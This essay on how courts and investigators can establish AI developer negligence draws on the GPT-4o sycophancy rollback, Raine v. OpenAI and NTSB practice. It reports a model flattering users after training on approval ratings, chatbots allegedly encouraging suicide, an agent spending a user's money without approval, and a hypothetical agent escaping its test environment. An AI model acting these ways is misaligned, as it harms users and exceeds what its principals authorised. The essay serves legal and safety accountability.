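In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later OpenAI published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

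OpenAI had carried out its usual review. It ran safety tests and automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, and had experienced staff try the model by hand. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and measures how they react. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed these impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

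The A/B test was a poor guide to this danger because people tend to like flattery. Suppose that 20% of updates are flattering, and that users approve of 80% of those and 60% of the others. Their approval then raises the probability that an update is flattering from 20% to 25%. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so it had partly trained the model to do well on the same kind of ratings that it counted in its A/B tests.

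The lack of a test for sycophancy is arguably stronger evidence of carelessness than OpenAI's decision to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought was the biggest mistake. A developer that held back a release whenever testers felt vaguely uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, yet no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI was adding such tests within a week of the rollback, which suggests that it could have added them earlier. According to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fairly expensive test would have cost little per user.

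Some of what happened looks more like bad luck. OpenAI had combined several changes that each seemed beneficial alone, and its early view was that the combination may have caused the problem. It also said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

OpenAI responded quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

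If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company carried out its review properly but had designed it badly. Outsiders have no test records to check the account against. The parts that embarrass OpenAI, such as the testers' warning, are more believable for that reason than its assurances about the rest of the process. OpenAI also promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. If a similar update gets through review again, outsiders will be able to point to an earlier incident and a broken promise, neither of which they had in April 2025.

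### Precautions already in use

If comparable developers already use a precaution, a careful developer will either use it too or have a reason for relying on something else, while a careless one may never have considered it. The precaution may also be missing for an innocent reason, which is that the products differ. A company whose model only answers questions does not need the controls that another company puts on agents with access to bank accounts.

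Outsiders can sometimes make this comparison without seeing internal files. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that after an AI system causes harm, courts examine its built-in safeguards as a proxy for the developer's standard of care. An investigator could check, for example, whether an agent asks its user before spending money. This works well for safeguards that are part of the product, but is much less useful for judging whether the developer tested them or read their alerts.

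The most useful comparison is often with the developer's own earlier practice. A developer that removes a safeguard cannot easily argue that the safeguard was unknown, impractical or too expensive, because the developer had been using it. The developer may still have had a good reason to remove it, such as that it blocked too many harmless requests. A careful developer would have written down that reason and an estimate of the risk it was accepting.

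### Monitoring and speed of response

When a problem appears after release, an inquiry can establish when the developer's systems first detected it, when a person looked at it and when the company acted. A careful developer has someone on duty with the authority to switch a feature off, and that person reads serious alerts instead of letting them pile up. A quick repair after press coverage is weak evidence of care, since a careless developer would also want to end the bad publicity. A long delay after staff understood the problem is much stronger evidence of carelessness, although a hasty repair can sometimes do more damage than a slow one.

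An automated alert about a user does not by itself show that the developer knew what the user would do. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning violence, and a monitor flags 90% of them and, by mistake, 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 10,090 people, but only 90 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, will be planning violence. The developer might still be at fault if nobody reviewed the flags.

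In a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

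A developer that denies knowledge may mean that the user wrote nothing revealing, in which case no monitoring would have helped. It may mean that the user wrote something alarming but no employee saw it, so the inquiry has to ask whether the monitoring was adequate. Or it may mean that an employee read the messages and judged them harmless, so the inquiry has to assess that judgement. The inquiry could tell which of these happened from the conversation logs, the times of any alerts and the reviewers' notes. A ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case is unlikely to settle it, because at that stage a court generally assumes that the alleged facts are true.

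If employees had read the user's violent messages and closed the account months before the attack, the developer could no longer claim to have known nothing. It would have to argue that the messages contained no threat specific enough to report, or that the police could not have prevented the attack even with a report.

### Would the missing precaution have prevented the failure?

A developer that skips a test it promised to run has broken its promise. To show that skipping the test caused the harm, a claimant must also establish three things: the test would have revealed the danger, the developer would have acted on the result, and that action would have prevented the harm. If each of these is 70% likely given the ones before it, all three together are only 34% likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so skipping the test probably did not cause the harm.

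The sycophancy case shows why the middle step is uncertain. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy and got a bad score, it would still have had to trust that score over its users' approval, and it had just trusted the same approval over its expert testers. A score might or might not have persuaded managers when the testers' impressions had failed to.

It is easier to show that a missing precaution caused a harm when the precaution would have directly prevented it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, which he could not afford. If the agent had needed his approval first, he would almost certainly have refused. By contrast, it is unclear whether another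 month of general testing would have revealed that the agent could do this.

Yao argues that courts should use the log of an agent's interaction with a user as their main evidence, because it shows where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The log is good evidence of what the model did, but to judge whether the developer was careful, investigators also need to know what the developer tested and what it chose not to restrict.

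Investigators can test what a precaution would have done more easily with AI than with barges and tugs, provided the developer has kept the version of the model that failed. They can run the skipped test now and see how often it reveals the problem, or restore a safeguard that the developer removed and replay the conversation. The results are imperfect because someone who knows what went wrong may design a better test than the developer would have run, and a user who received a different answer would have written different messages afterwards. But they would still be better evidence than two experts' opinions about what might have happened.

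Yao explains that California's AB 316 prevents those who develop, modify or use an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. They can still argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm.

### Shortened testing in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on 11 April that year after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI released the sycophancy update two weeks after his death, so the update cannot have contributed to it.

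The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing before the May 2024 launch, in violation of its own protocols, and that people at the company overrode recommendations to delay the launch for safety reasons. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a parallel suit, alleges more specifically that Altman personally overruled the safety team and that OpenAI cut months of testing to one week. According to that complaint, an employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe.

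If OpenAI's records confirm these allegations, they will be serious evidence of carelessness. To connect that carelessness to Adam's death, the Raines would still have to show that the missing tests would have revealed how GPT-4o responded to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation, and that OpenAI would then have changed the model in a way that protected him. OpenAI also had 11 months between the launch and his death to discover the problem in other ways, so the lost weeks of testing may matter less than what it did, or failed to do, after the launch.

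The amended complaint, from October 2025, gives more weight to a different allegation, that five days before the launch OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse when users raised self-harm. The new instructions allegedly told the model to stay in the conversation but not to encourage self-harm. The complaint also alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. In a one-page summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the family's lawyers say these allegations come from the company's own policy documents and describe their new theory as intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference. TIME (2025) reported that the new theory could increase the damages, but that the lawyers will have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

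The new allegation is also easier to connect to the harm. Investigators could restore the old rule and see how the model responds to Adam's messages, whereas they would have to guess what a missing test would have found. The complaint alleges that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January, before the February change, to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. This fits the family's account, but his distress could also have been growing for other reasons, so the timing alone does not establish the cause.

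OpenAI's answer, filed on 25 November 2025, focuses on causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued Adam's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI wrote that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters.

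The family's lawyer complained that OpenAI had not addressed the claim that it rushed GPT-4o to market, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). The news aggregator Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* describes OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit as a general denial, which disputes every allegation without having to offer another version of events. The length of the testing is in dispute, so, but the answer gives outsiders little help in judging how long it lasted.

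If the figure is right, the more than 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued. Whether OpenAI took reasonable care depends partly on what else it could have done by then, such as ending the conversations or passing them to a person, and on how often those measures would have been triggered by mistake for other users.

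None of these allegations has been through a trial. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with other suits against OpenAI. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among the cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 suits, which the judge had paused until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 and said the proceeding would probably deal with shared discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In October 2026, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

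### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how well it separates careless developers from careful ones. The percentages are invented to show the reasoning, since nobody has measured them, and the ranking matters more than the numbers.

| What an inquiry finds | Share of careful developers | Share of careless developers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific, serious warning with no follow-up | 2% | 30% | 15 |
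| A safeguard removed with no recorded safety reasoning | 3% | 30% | 10 |
| A known failure left uncorrected for weeks | 4% | 30% | 7.5 |
| A promised test skipped or shortened, with no recorded reason | 6% | 36% | 6 |
| No equivalent of a precaution that comparable developers use | 15% | 45% | 3 |
| An objection that managers considered and overruled | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| A polished safety policy and a large safety budget | 90% | 80% | 0.9 |

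The top-ranked evidence is strong because it shows that the developer knew about a particular danger, or already had a working safeguard against it, and had time to act, so ignorance and chance explain little. A skipped test ranks somewhat lower because the developer may not have known of any danger, or may have had a good reason for changing the plan and forgotten to record it. Comparisons with other developers are limited because products differ and outsiders know little about what those developers actually do.

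Outsiders should check that the findings are separate before multiplying these ratios together. An ignored warning, an overruled objection and a skipped test may all come from one memo in which an engineer asked for a test and a manager refused. Multiplying their ratios would count that one decision three times and give a combined ratio of 108 (15 × 1.2 × 6).

Polished policies rank at the bottom because a careless developer can hire people to write them, and has good reason to. Given the figures in the table, finding a polished policy and a large budget lowers the probability of carelessness only from 50% to 47%. A decision that required the developer to give something up is much better evidence of care. If 40% of careful developers and 5% of careless ones have postponed a valuable release because of a safety test, finding such a delay lowers the probability of carelessness from 50% to 11%.

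Safety budgets are also weak evidence because the money may have nothing to do with the failure. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it maintained a façade of safety. As one example, the states say OpenAI did not fulfill a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. Even if they prove that OpenAI broke this pledge, they would still have to show what the missing research would have discovered before they could connect it to anyone's injury. Keeping the pledge would not have shown that OpenAI tested any particular model properly, either.

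## Who must prove fault when the developer holds the records

The claimant in a negligence case has to prove that the developer was careless, but the strongest evidence, such as a warning that nobody followed up or a test that managers cut short, is usually in the developer's files. A parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot may start with little more than the chat history.

Ramakrishnan expects that, after a flagrant failure, discovery will probably give a claimant enough evidence to put before a jury. He worries about the cost. Suppose a claimant has an 80% chance of proving carelessness and must spend $600,000 on lawyers and experts to do it. If the damages would be $2 million, the claimant gains $1 million on average by suing. If they would be $500,000, the claimant loses $200,000 on average and will not sue, despite having a strong case.

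The claimant also needs someone who can explain the documents. Many of the relevant experts work for the leading developers, and many outside experts used to. Ramakrishnan supposes that many of these former employees still hold shares in their old firms. Independent testers have a reason not to testify against developers, because they rely on them for access to models.

### Producing evidence and persuading the jury

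The law divides the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in one's favour. If the judge decides that a claimant has not met it, the case ends without a jury verdict. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the jury cannot decide after hearing all the evidence. In a negligence case, the claimant normally carries this burden.

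Suppose a claimant's only evidence is a chat history. If the judge rules that no reasonable jury could infer carelessness from it, the developer wins without explaining how it tested the model. If the judge lets the case continue, the developer would be wise to explain its testing, but it still wins if the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced. A court can therefore help a claimant meet the burden of production without shifting the burden of persuasion to the developer.

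### When an accident is evidence of negligence

Courts have long helped some injured people who could not show exactly what the defendant did wrong. In Liverpool, a barrel of flour fell from a window above a shop and hit a passer-by named Byrne. He could not say what the shop's staff had done wrong, and his claim failed at trial for lack of evidence. The Court of Exchequer reversed that decision in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863). Chief Baron Pollock thought that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that it would be absurd to make the injured man call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it. The shopkeeper could still try to show that he had not been careless. The doctrine is named after a Latin phrase Pollock used, *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

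American courts adopted the doctrine, and Ramakrishnan describes two versions of it. The older version depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. The newer one comes from the Third Restatement. Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow them. Under this version, a jury may infer negligence from a type of accident "that ordinarily happens as a result of the negligence of a class of actors" to which the defendant belongs. Ramakrishnan prefers it for AI, because control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones.

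The newer version is a rule about likelihood, and it is easy to misapply. Suppose 100 careful warehouses each drop a barrel once in 1,000 years, and ten careless ones each drop a barrel once in ten years. Over a century, the careful warehouses drop ten barrels and the careless ones drop 100, so 91% of falling barrels come from careless warehouses. If there were 10,000 careful warehouses instead, they would drop 1,000 barrels in a century, and only 9% of falling barrels would come from careless warehouses. A careful warehouse almost never drops a barrel in either case, but a jury would be right to infer negligence only in the first.

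### Suicide, jailbreaks and wrong diagnoses

The inference of negligence is most plausible when a chatbot urges a user to commit suicide. Developers know that people in distress talk to chatbots, and they can test for this danger and monitor conversations for it. If a model encourages suicide over weeks of conversation, several safeguards have probably failed or never existed. A single ambiguous sentence is weaker evidence, since even a well-tested model will occasionally produce one.

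If a determined expert breaks a model's safeguards, that alone does not suggest the developer was negligent, because experts can break careful developers' models too. The claimant would also need to show, for example, that the expert used a method already circulating online.

A plausible but wrong diagnosis is also poor evidence of negligence by itself. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) points out that some harm is inevitable in complex medical care, so prospective patients need to know whether a particular harm was avoidable. Suppose that 499 of every 500 people with a certain kind of headache have a migraine and one has a tumour. A model that says "probably a migraine" gives the best available answer every time and is wrong about one person in 500. The error would be stronger evidence of negligence if the model had ignored a symptom that every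 medical student learns to recognise, or had recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug.

### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule for when courts should infer that an AI developer was negligent. If the claimant shows that a model malfunctioned, the case could go to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence that the developer was careless. Many states already have a similar rule for products, under which an obvious malfunction can be evidence of a defect.

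He offers two main definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it behaves much as a person might and does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or third parties. A chatbot that urges suicide meets both definitions, while the wrong diagnosis probably meets neither, because people know diagnoses can be wrong.

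The jailbreak is harder to classify. If an expert gets a model to write ransomware, the model has done something that could well be a crime for a human programmer, but the same expert might have jailbroken any developer's model. The criminal-law definition measures how bad the behaviour was, not how reliably a careful developer can prevent it. The definition based on expectations has a similar weakness, because the public may clearly expect something no developer can yet achieve.

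Ramakrishnan describes a weaker version of the rule, which lets the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction, and a stronger one, which makes the developer prove that it took reasonable care.

| Rule | If neither side offers evidence beyond the malfunction | If the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden, no inference | The judge ends the case | The developer wins |
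| Weaker version | The jury may find for either side | The developer wins |
| Stronger version | The claimant wins on breach | The claimant wins on breach |

Ramakrishnan thinks even the weaker version would substantially ease the claimant's problem. Under both versions, a developer can still defend itself with evidence that it took care, so it keeps some incentive to be careful.

### If careful developers' models malfunction too

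Ramakrishnan justifies the inference by arguing that an egregious malfunction probably means the developer either did not use a precaution that would have revealed a highly significant risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This leaves out a developer that reduced the risk as far as was reasonable but served so many users that the remaining risk still produced some terrible conversations. He allows for such cases by calling a malfunction a powerful but not necessarily conclusive indication of negligence.

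The inference can hold even if careful developers' models sometimes malfunction badly. Nobody has measured the real figures, but suppose there are 20 developers, half of them careful, each with the same large number of users. Each careful developer's model urges suicide in ten conversations a year and each careless developer's model in 100. If every such conversation leads to a claim, 1,000 of the 1,100 claims a year, or 91%, will be against careless developers. But if only four of the 20 developers are careless, and care reduces these conversations only from 100 to 80 per developer, just 24% of claims will be against careless developers.

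Even in the favourable case, a court that always found for the claimant would be wrong in every claim against the ten careful developers, who would in effect face strict liability. The court could decide more accurately if it had the developer's failure count and exposure. Usually only the developer has both figures, and under either version of the malfunction doctrine a careful developer would have good reason to produce them. The claimant's experts would still have to check how the developer had counted.

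### Proving that the lapse caused the harm

The malfunction doctrine concerns only carelessness, so the claimant must still prove causation. Ramakrishnan argues that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This reasoning could help a claimant when the developer skipped a test that would have prevented only 20 of every 100 harms. It would also make some developers pay for harms that the test would not have prevented.

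In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), the California Supreme Court made a motel's owners prove that their safety violation had not caused two deaths. A father and his young son had drowned, with nobody watching, in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in the absence of one. The court shifted the burden of proof partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A claimant could make the same argument against a developer that let an agent operate without recording its actions, since those records would have shown whether a missing safeguard would have prevented the harm.

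### Destroyed records and silence

Courts also draw inferences against a party who withholds evidence. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

Modern courts are more cautious about lost electronic records, because people often lose data by accident. Under the American federal rules, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the party responsible intended to keep the other side from using them. This distinction makes sense. A careful developer may well delete all conversations after 30 days to protect users' privacy, so routine deletion is weak evidence that the records were unfavourable. Such a developer is much less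 likely to delete one user's conversations the day after learning of his death.

In some cases, the developer never had the records. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that lets anyone download its model and has no logs of how people use it, so the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show that the attacker used the model. The lack of logs doesn't suggest that this developer is hiding anything, but it gives developers a perverse reason to prefer the riskier kind of release. Under negligence law, a court could still ask whether releasing the model that way was reasonable.

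A developer may also have records and say nothing about them. Economists call the argument for assuming the worst in such cases unravelling. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100 that it can publish but cannot falsify. The developers with the highest scores will publish them. Outsiders will then think less of the silent ones, so the best of those will publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. The argument works only if outsiders know the score exists and publishing it costs little.

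If developers can easily publish their test records after a failure, 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones might do so. A careless developer is then eight times as likely as a careful one to stay silent, so silence raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 89%. If the records would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, perhaps only 30% of careful developers would publish them, and silence would raise the probability only to 53%.

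Lawsuits give careful developers another reason to say little. Ramakrishnan explains that a record of diligent testing can support a developer's defence but also gives claimants evidence that the developer knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues more hopefully that comprehensive safety documentation can benefit everyone involved, including developers. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a liable developer failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, though he doubts this would fully correct the incentives.

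A developer's silence is usually more informative in court than in the press, because a judge can order the other side to keep documents confidential. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Almost any developer would say this, so the test plans, dates and full results would be much better evidence. A first filing seldom includes such records, so their absence from it means little. But if a developer refused a specific request for them, even under a confidentiality order, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the records were damaging.

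### What a lawsuit reveals to everyone else

Making claimants prove fault also has the advantage that their lawyers investigate how and why the harm happened. In medical cases, future patients can use what the lawyers find. In the 1990s, some doctors' organisations lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability for medical injuries, even though this would have made doctors easier to sue successfully. Jacob and Shapira think they did so because insurers usually pay the damages, whereas a doctor found negligent may lose patients.

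Customers and investors seem to care about the difference. A 1989 study by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, cited by Jacob and Shapira, found that airlines' share prices fell after crashes that the *Wall Street Journal* blamed on causes within the company, such as poor maintenance, but not after those it blamed on outside causes, such as unexpected weather. If the public learned the causes of AI failures as reliably, careful developers would lose less business through bad luck.

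A case can be informative without reaching a verdict. The *Chicago Tribune* used documents from settled lawsuits to show how dangerous certain cribs and car seats were. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, similarly argues that lawsuits produce useful information about what precautions cost and achieve. He thinks courts have some advantages over government agencies here, including two opposing sides and greater distance from interest groups.

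Broken promises may be an exception to the case for requiring proof of fault. *An Information-Production Theory of Contract Law* (Shapira, Jacob and Kaplan, 2024) argues that strict liability in contract cases often produces valuable information of its own by revealing who tends to overpromise. Suppose a developer guarantees a hospital a maximum error rate and repeatedly exceeds it. Other customers would want to know this even if the developer had been careful.

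The penalty to a developer's reputation has limits. Jacob and Shapira report that share prices fall sharply when a company deceives its customers or investors, but only mildly when it harms third parties, such as by polluting. A developer whose agent attacks a stranger's computers may therefore lose little business. Customers also have no better alternative if every developer faces the same accusation. And courts make mistakes, although Jacob and Shapira argue that a court with access to internal documents will often judge a company's conduct more accurately than the public would without those documents.

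Ramakrishnan accepts that some of this information would be lost under the malfunction doctrine, since claimants would have less need to investigate. His main reply is that it is arguably wrong to make an injured person with a very strong case pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. He acknowledges that a court may sometimes have to refuse compensation because awarding it would discourage a valuable activity and so harm other people. He also expects little information to be lost in practice, because the first suits against AI developers already contain detailed allegations of carelessness, which can increase the damages.

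The moral reply is persuasive if most claimants who rely on a malfunction have strong cases, which again depends on how often careful developers' models malfunction. The practical reply overlooks that a rule that makes claims easier to win also gives developers more reason to settle before they have to hand over their files. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five suits over harm to young chatbot users, so no jury will decide whether the companies were careless. Jacob and Shapira want judges to consider the public's interest in information before they seal documents or enforce secret settlements. This would make public more of what a lawsuit uncovers without requiring the claimant to prove more.

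## How accident investigations establish causes

When a lawsuit settles early, the public may never learn why the harm occurred. After a plane crash in the United States, however, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates the cause even if nobody sues, and it publishes its findings. Several proposals for investigating AI failures are modeled on the NTSB.

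### From notification to report

When the NTSB learns of a major accident, it sends a team to the site, as it describes in *The Investigative Process*. According to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, the team includes specialists in fields such as engines, weather, air traffic control and human performance. A large investigation can involve more than 100 technical experts from as many as a dozen organisations, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

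The team has to secure evidence before it disappears. Investigators recover the flight data recorder, which stores readings such as speed and altitude, and the cockpit voice recorder. The NTSB's own specialists can read both, so investigators don't have to rely on the airline's account of the recordings. They also collect maintenance records and interview the people involved.

The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it asks other organisations for help. *The Party System* explains that the NTSB can make the airline and the manufacturer "parties" to the investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, is always a party. The parties supply technical experts, who work under the NTSB's direction, but may not send lawyers. Participants sign a form that forbids them to withhold relevant information, and the NTSB can remove a party that obstructs the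 investigation.

The manufacturer's engineers usually know the aircraft best, but their employer may be at fault. *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB by the research institute RAND, found that including them in investigations works well in most circumstances, but that such conflicts of interest may jeopardise an investigation.

The NTSB limits the danger by separating the facts from the explanation. Each group of investigators writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB makes it public. The parties may then submit their own theories of the cause, which the NTSB also publishes, but only NTSB staff analyse the evidence and draft the final report. The five board members vote on the probable cause and on recommendations to prevent another accident. The process usually takes one to two years.

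The probable cause of an accident can be a decision made before the last mistake. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Aero Corner reports that the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. The NTSB can criticise the FAA because the two agencies are not part of the same department.

However, the NTSB cannot make anyone follow its advice. It issued 50 recommendations after the collision. WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) reports that since 2008 the NTSB had been urging one of the most important measures, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft.

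### Why the report does not assign legal blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for these investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under these rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, and any court case must be separate from the investigation. American regulations similarly describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding with no opposing sides. If the crash turns out to be a crime, the FBI or the police take over.

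Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB report in a suit for damages over the accident. Without this rule, a finding of probable cause could decide who pays hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies would have reason to contest every sentence and coach their engineers before each interview.

Courts can still use most of the underlying facts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) distinguishes the board's report from the investigators' factual reports, which the law allows as evidence. Investigators may also testify about what they personally saw if the information is not reasonably available elsewhere. If they find that a bolt was missing from a door and conclude that this caused the crash, a jury may hear about the bolt but not the conclusion, so each side has to hire experts to argue about the cause.

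Claimants have to take the facts from a document that is admissible in court. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a helicopter case in which one side argued that it could use factual information from the NTSB's investigation. The court still excluded the board's report, along with the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

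A report that assigns no legal blame can still embarrass a company. If it describes an inspection that managers cancelled to save money, customers and investors can hold that against the company, because Section 1154(b) restricts only the report's use in court.

### Individual error and organisational failure

The psychologist James Reason developed the best-known way of tracing an accident's causes beyond the person who made the last mistake. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are errors by people doing the work. Others are weaknesses that managers or designers created long before, such as poor training or an alarm that sounds so often that people ignore it.

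An agent might escape from a test environment because an engineer mistyped a network rule. But a second engineer should have checked the rule, a firewall should have blocked the connection, and a monitor should have alerted someone. If each of these four defences, including the first engineer's own care, fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If understaffing raises each failure rate to 30%, all four will fail together 81 times in 10,000, making such an escape 81 times as likely. Investigators should therefore look for something that weakened every defence at once.

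Reason recommended judging the individual with the substitution test, which he credited to Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine replacing the person with a competent colleague who has similar training and the same information. If the colleague would probably have done the same, punishing the person will not prevent the next accident. Investigators can also ask real colleagues what they would have done. If nine out of ten engineers would have approved the network rule because the checking software marked it as safe, investigators should focus more on the software than on the engineer.

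When judging blame, James Reason also asked whether the person meant to cause harm, knowingly broke a workable rule, or had made similar mistakes before. In what he called a just culture, an organisation punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes, so that people will report their mistakes. Everyone has to know beforehand which conduct will be punished.

Outsiders can apply the same test to a developer's managers by asking whether another competent developer with the same test results and warnings would have released the model. This is close to the legal standard of reasonable care. However, like a comparison with industry custom, it would miss a danger that every developer ignores.

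### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however well people run them. Complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small failures in such a system will sometimes combine into a disaster. Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex.

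His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, replied that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident even in Perrow's sense. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the meltdown. Hopkins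 found similar management failures behind other famous accidents and thought Perrow's theory applied to very few accidents. Perrow accepted that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not normal accidents.

Perrow's defenders can answer that investigators will find an ignored warning after almost any accident, because large organisations receive so many warnings. The sociologist John Downer defended him differently, pointing out that engineers have to rely on theories and tests that may be wrong in ways nobody has yet discovered. His example was an Aloha Airlines jet that lost part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988, after many small cracks in the metal joined up. Downer thought existing knowledge could not have ruled out this failure, but the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for not detecting the damage.

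Hopkins is more convincing on Three Mile Island, because the warning described the same valve and the same mistake by the operators. Perrow may still be right that complex systems will have some accidents that no warning would have prevented. A developer that calls its failure a normal accident should therefore have to show that it had no specific warning. Even if it had none, somebody still chose to run the system. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power because he considered its accidents both inevitable and too harmful. Lord Reid took a similar view of cricket on an unsuitable ground.

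### How the Columbia investigators told chance from neglect

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August.

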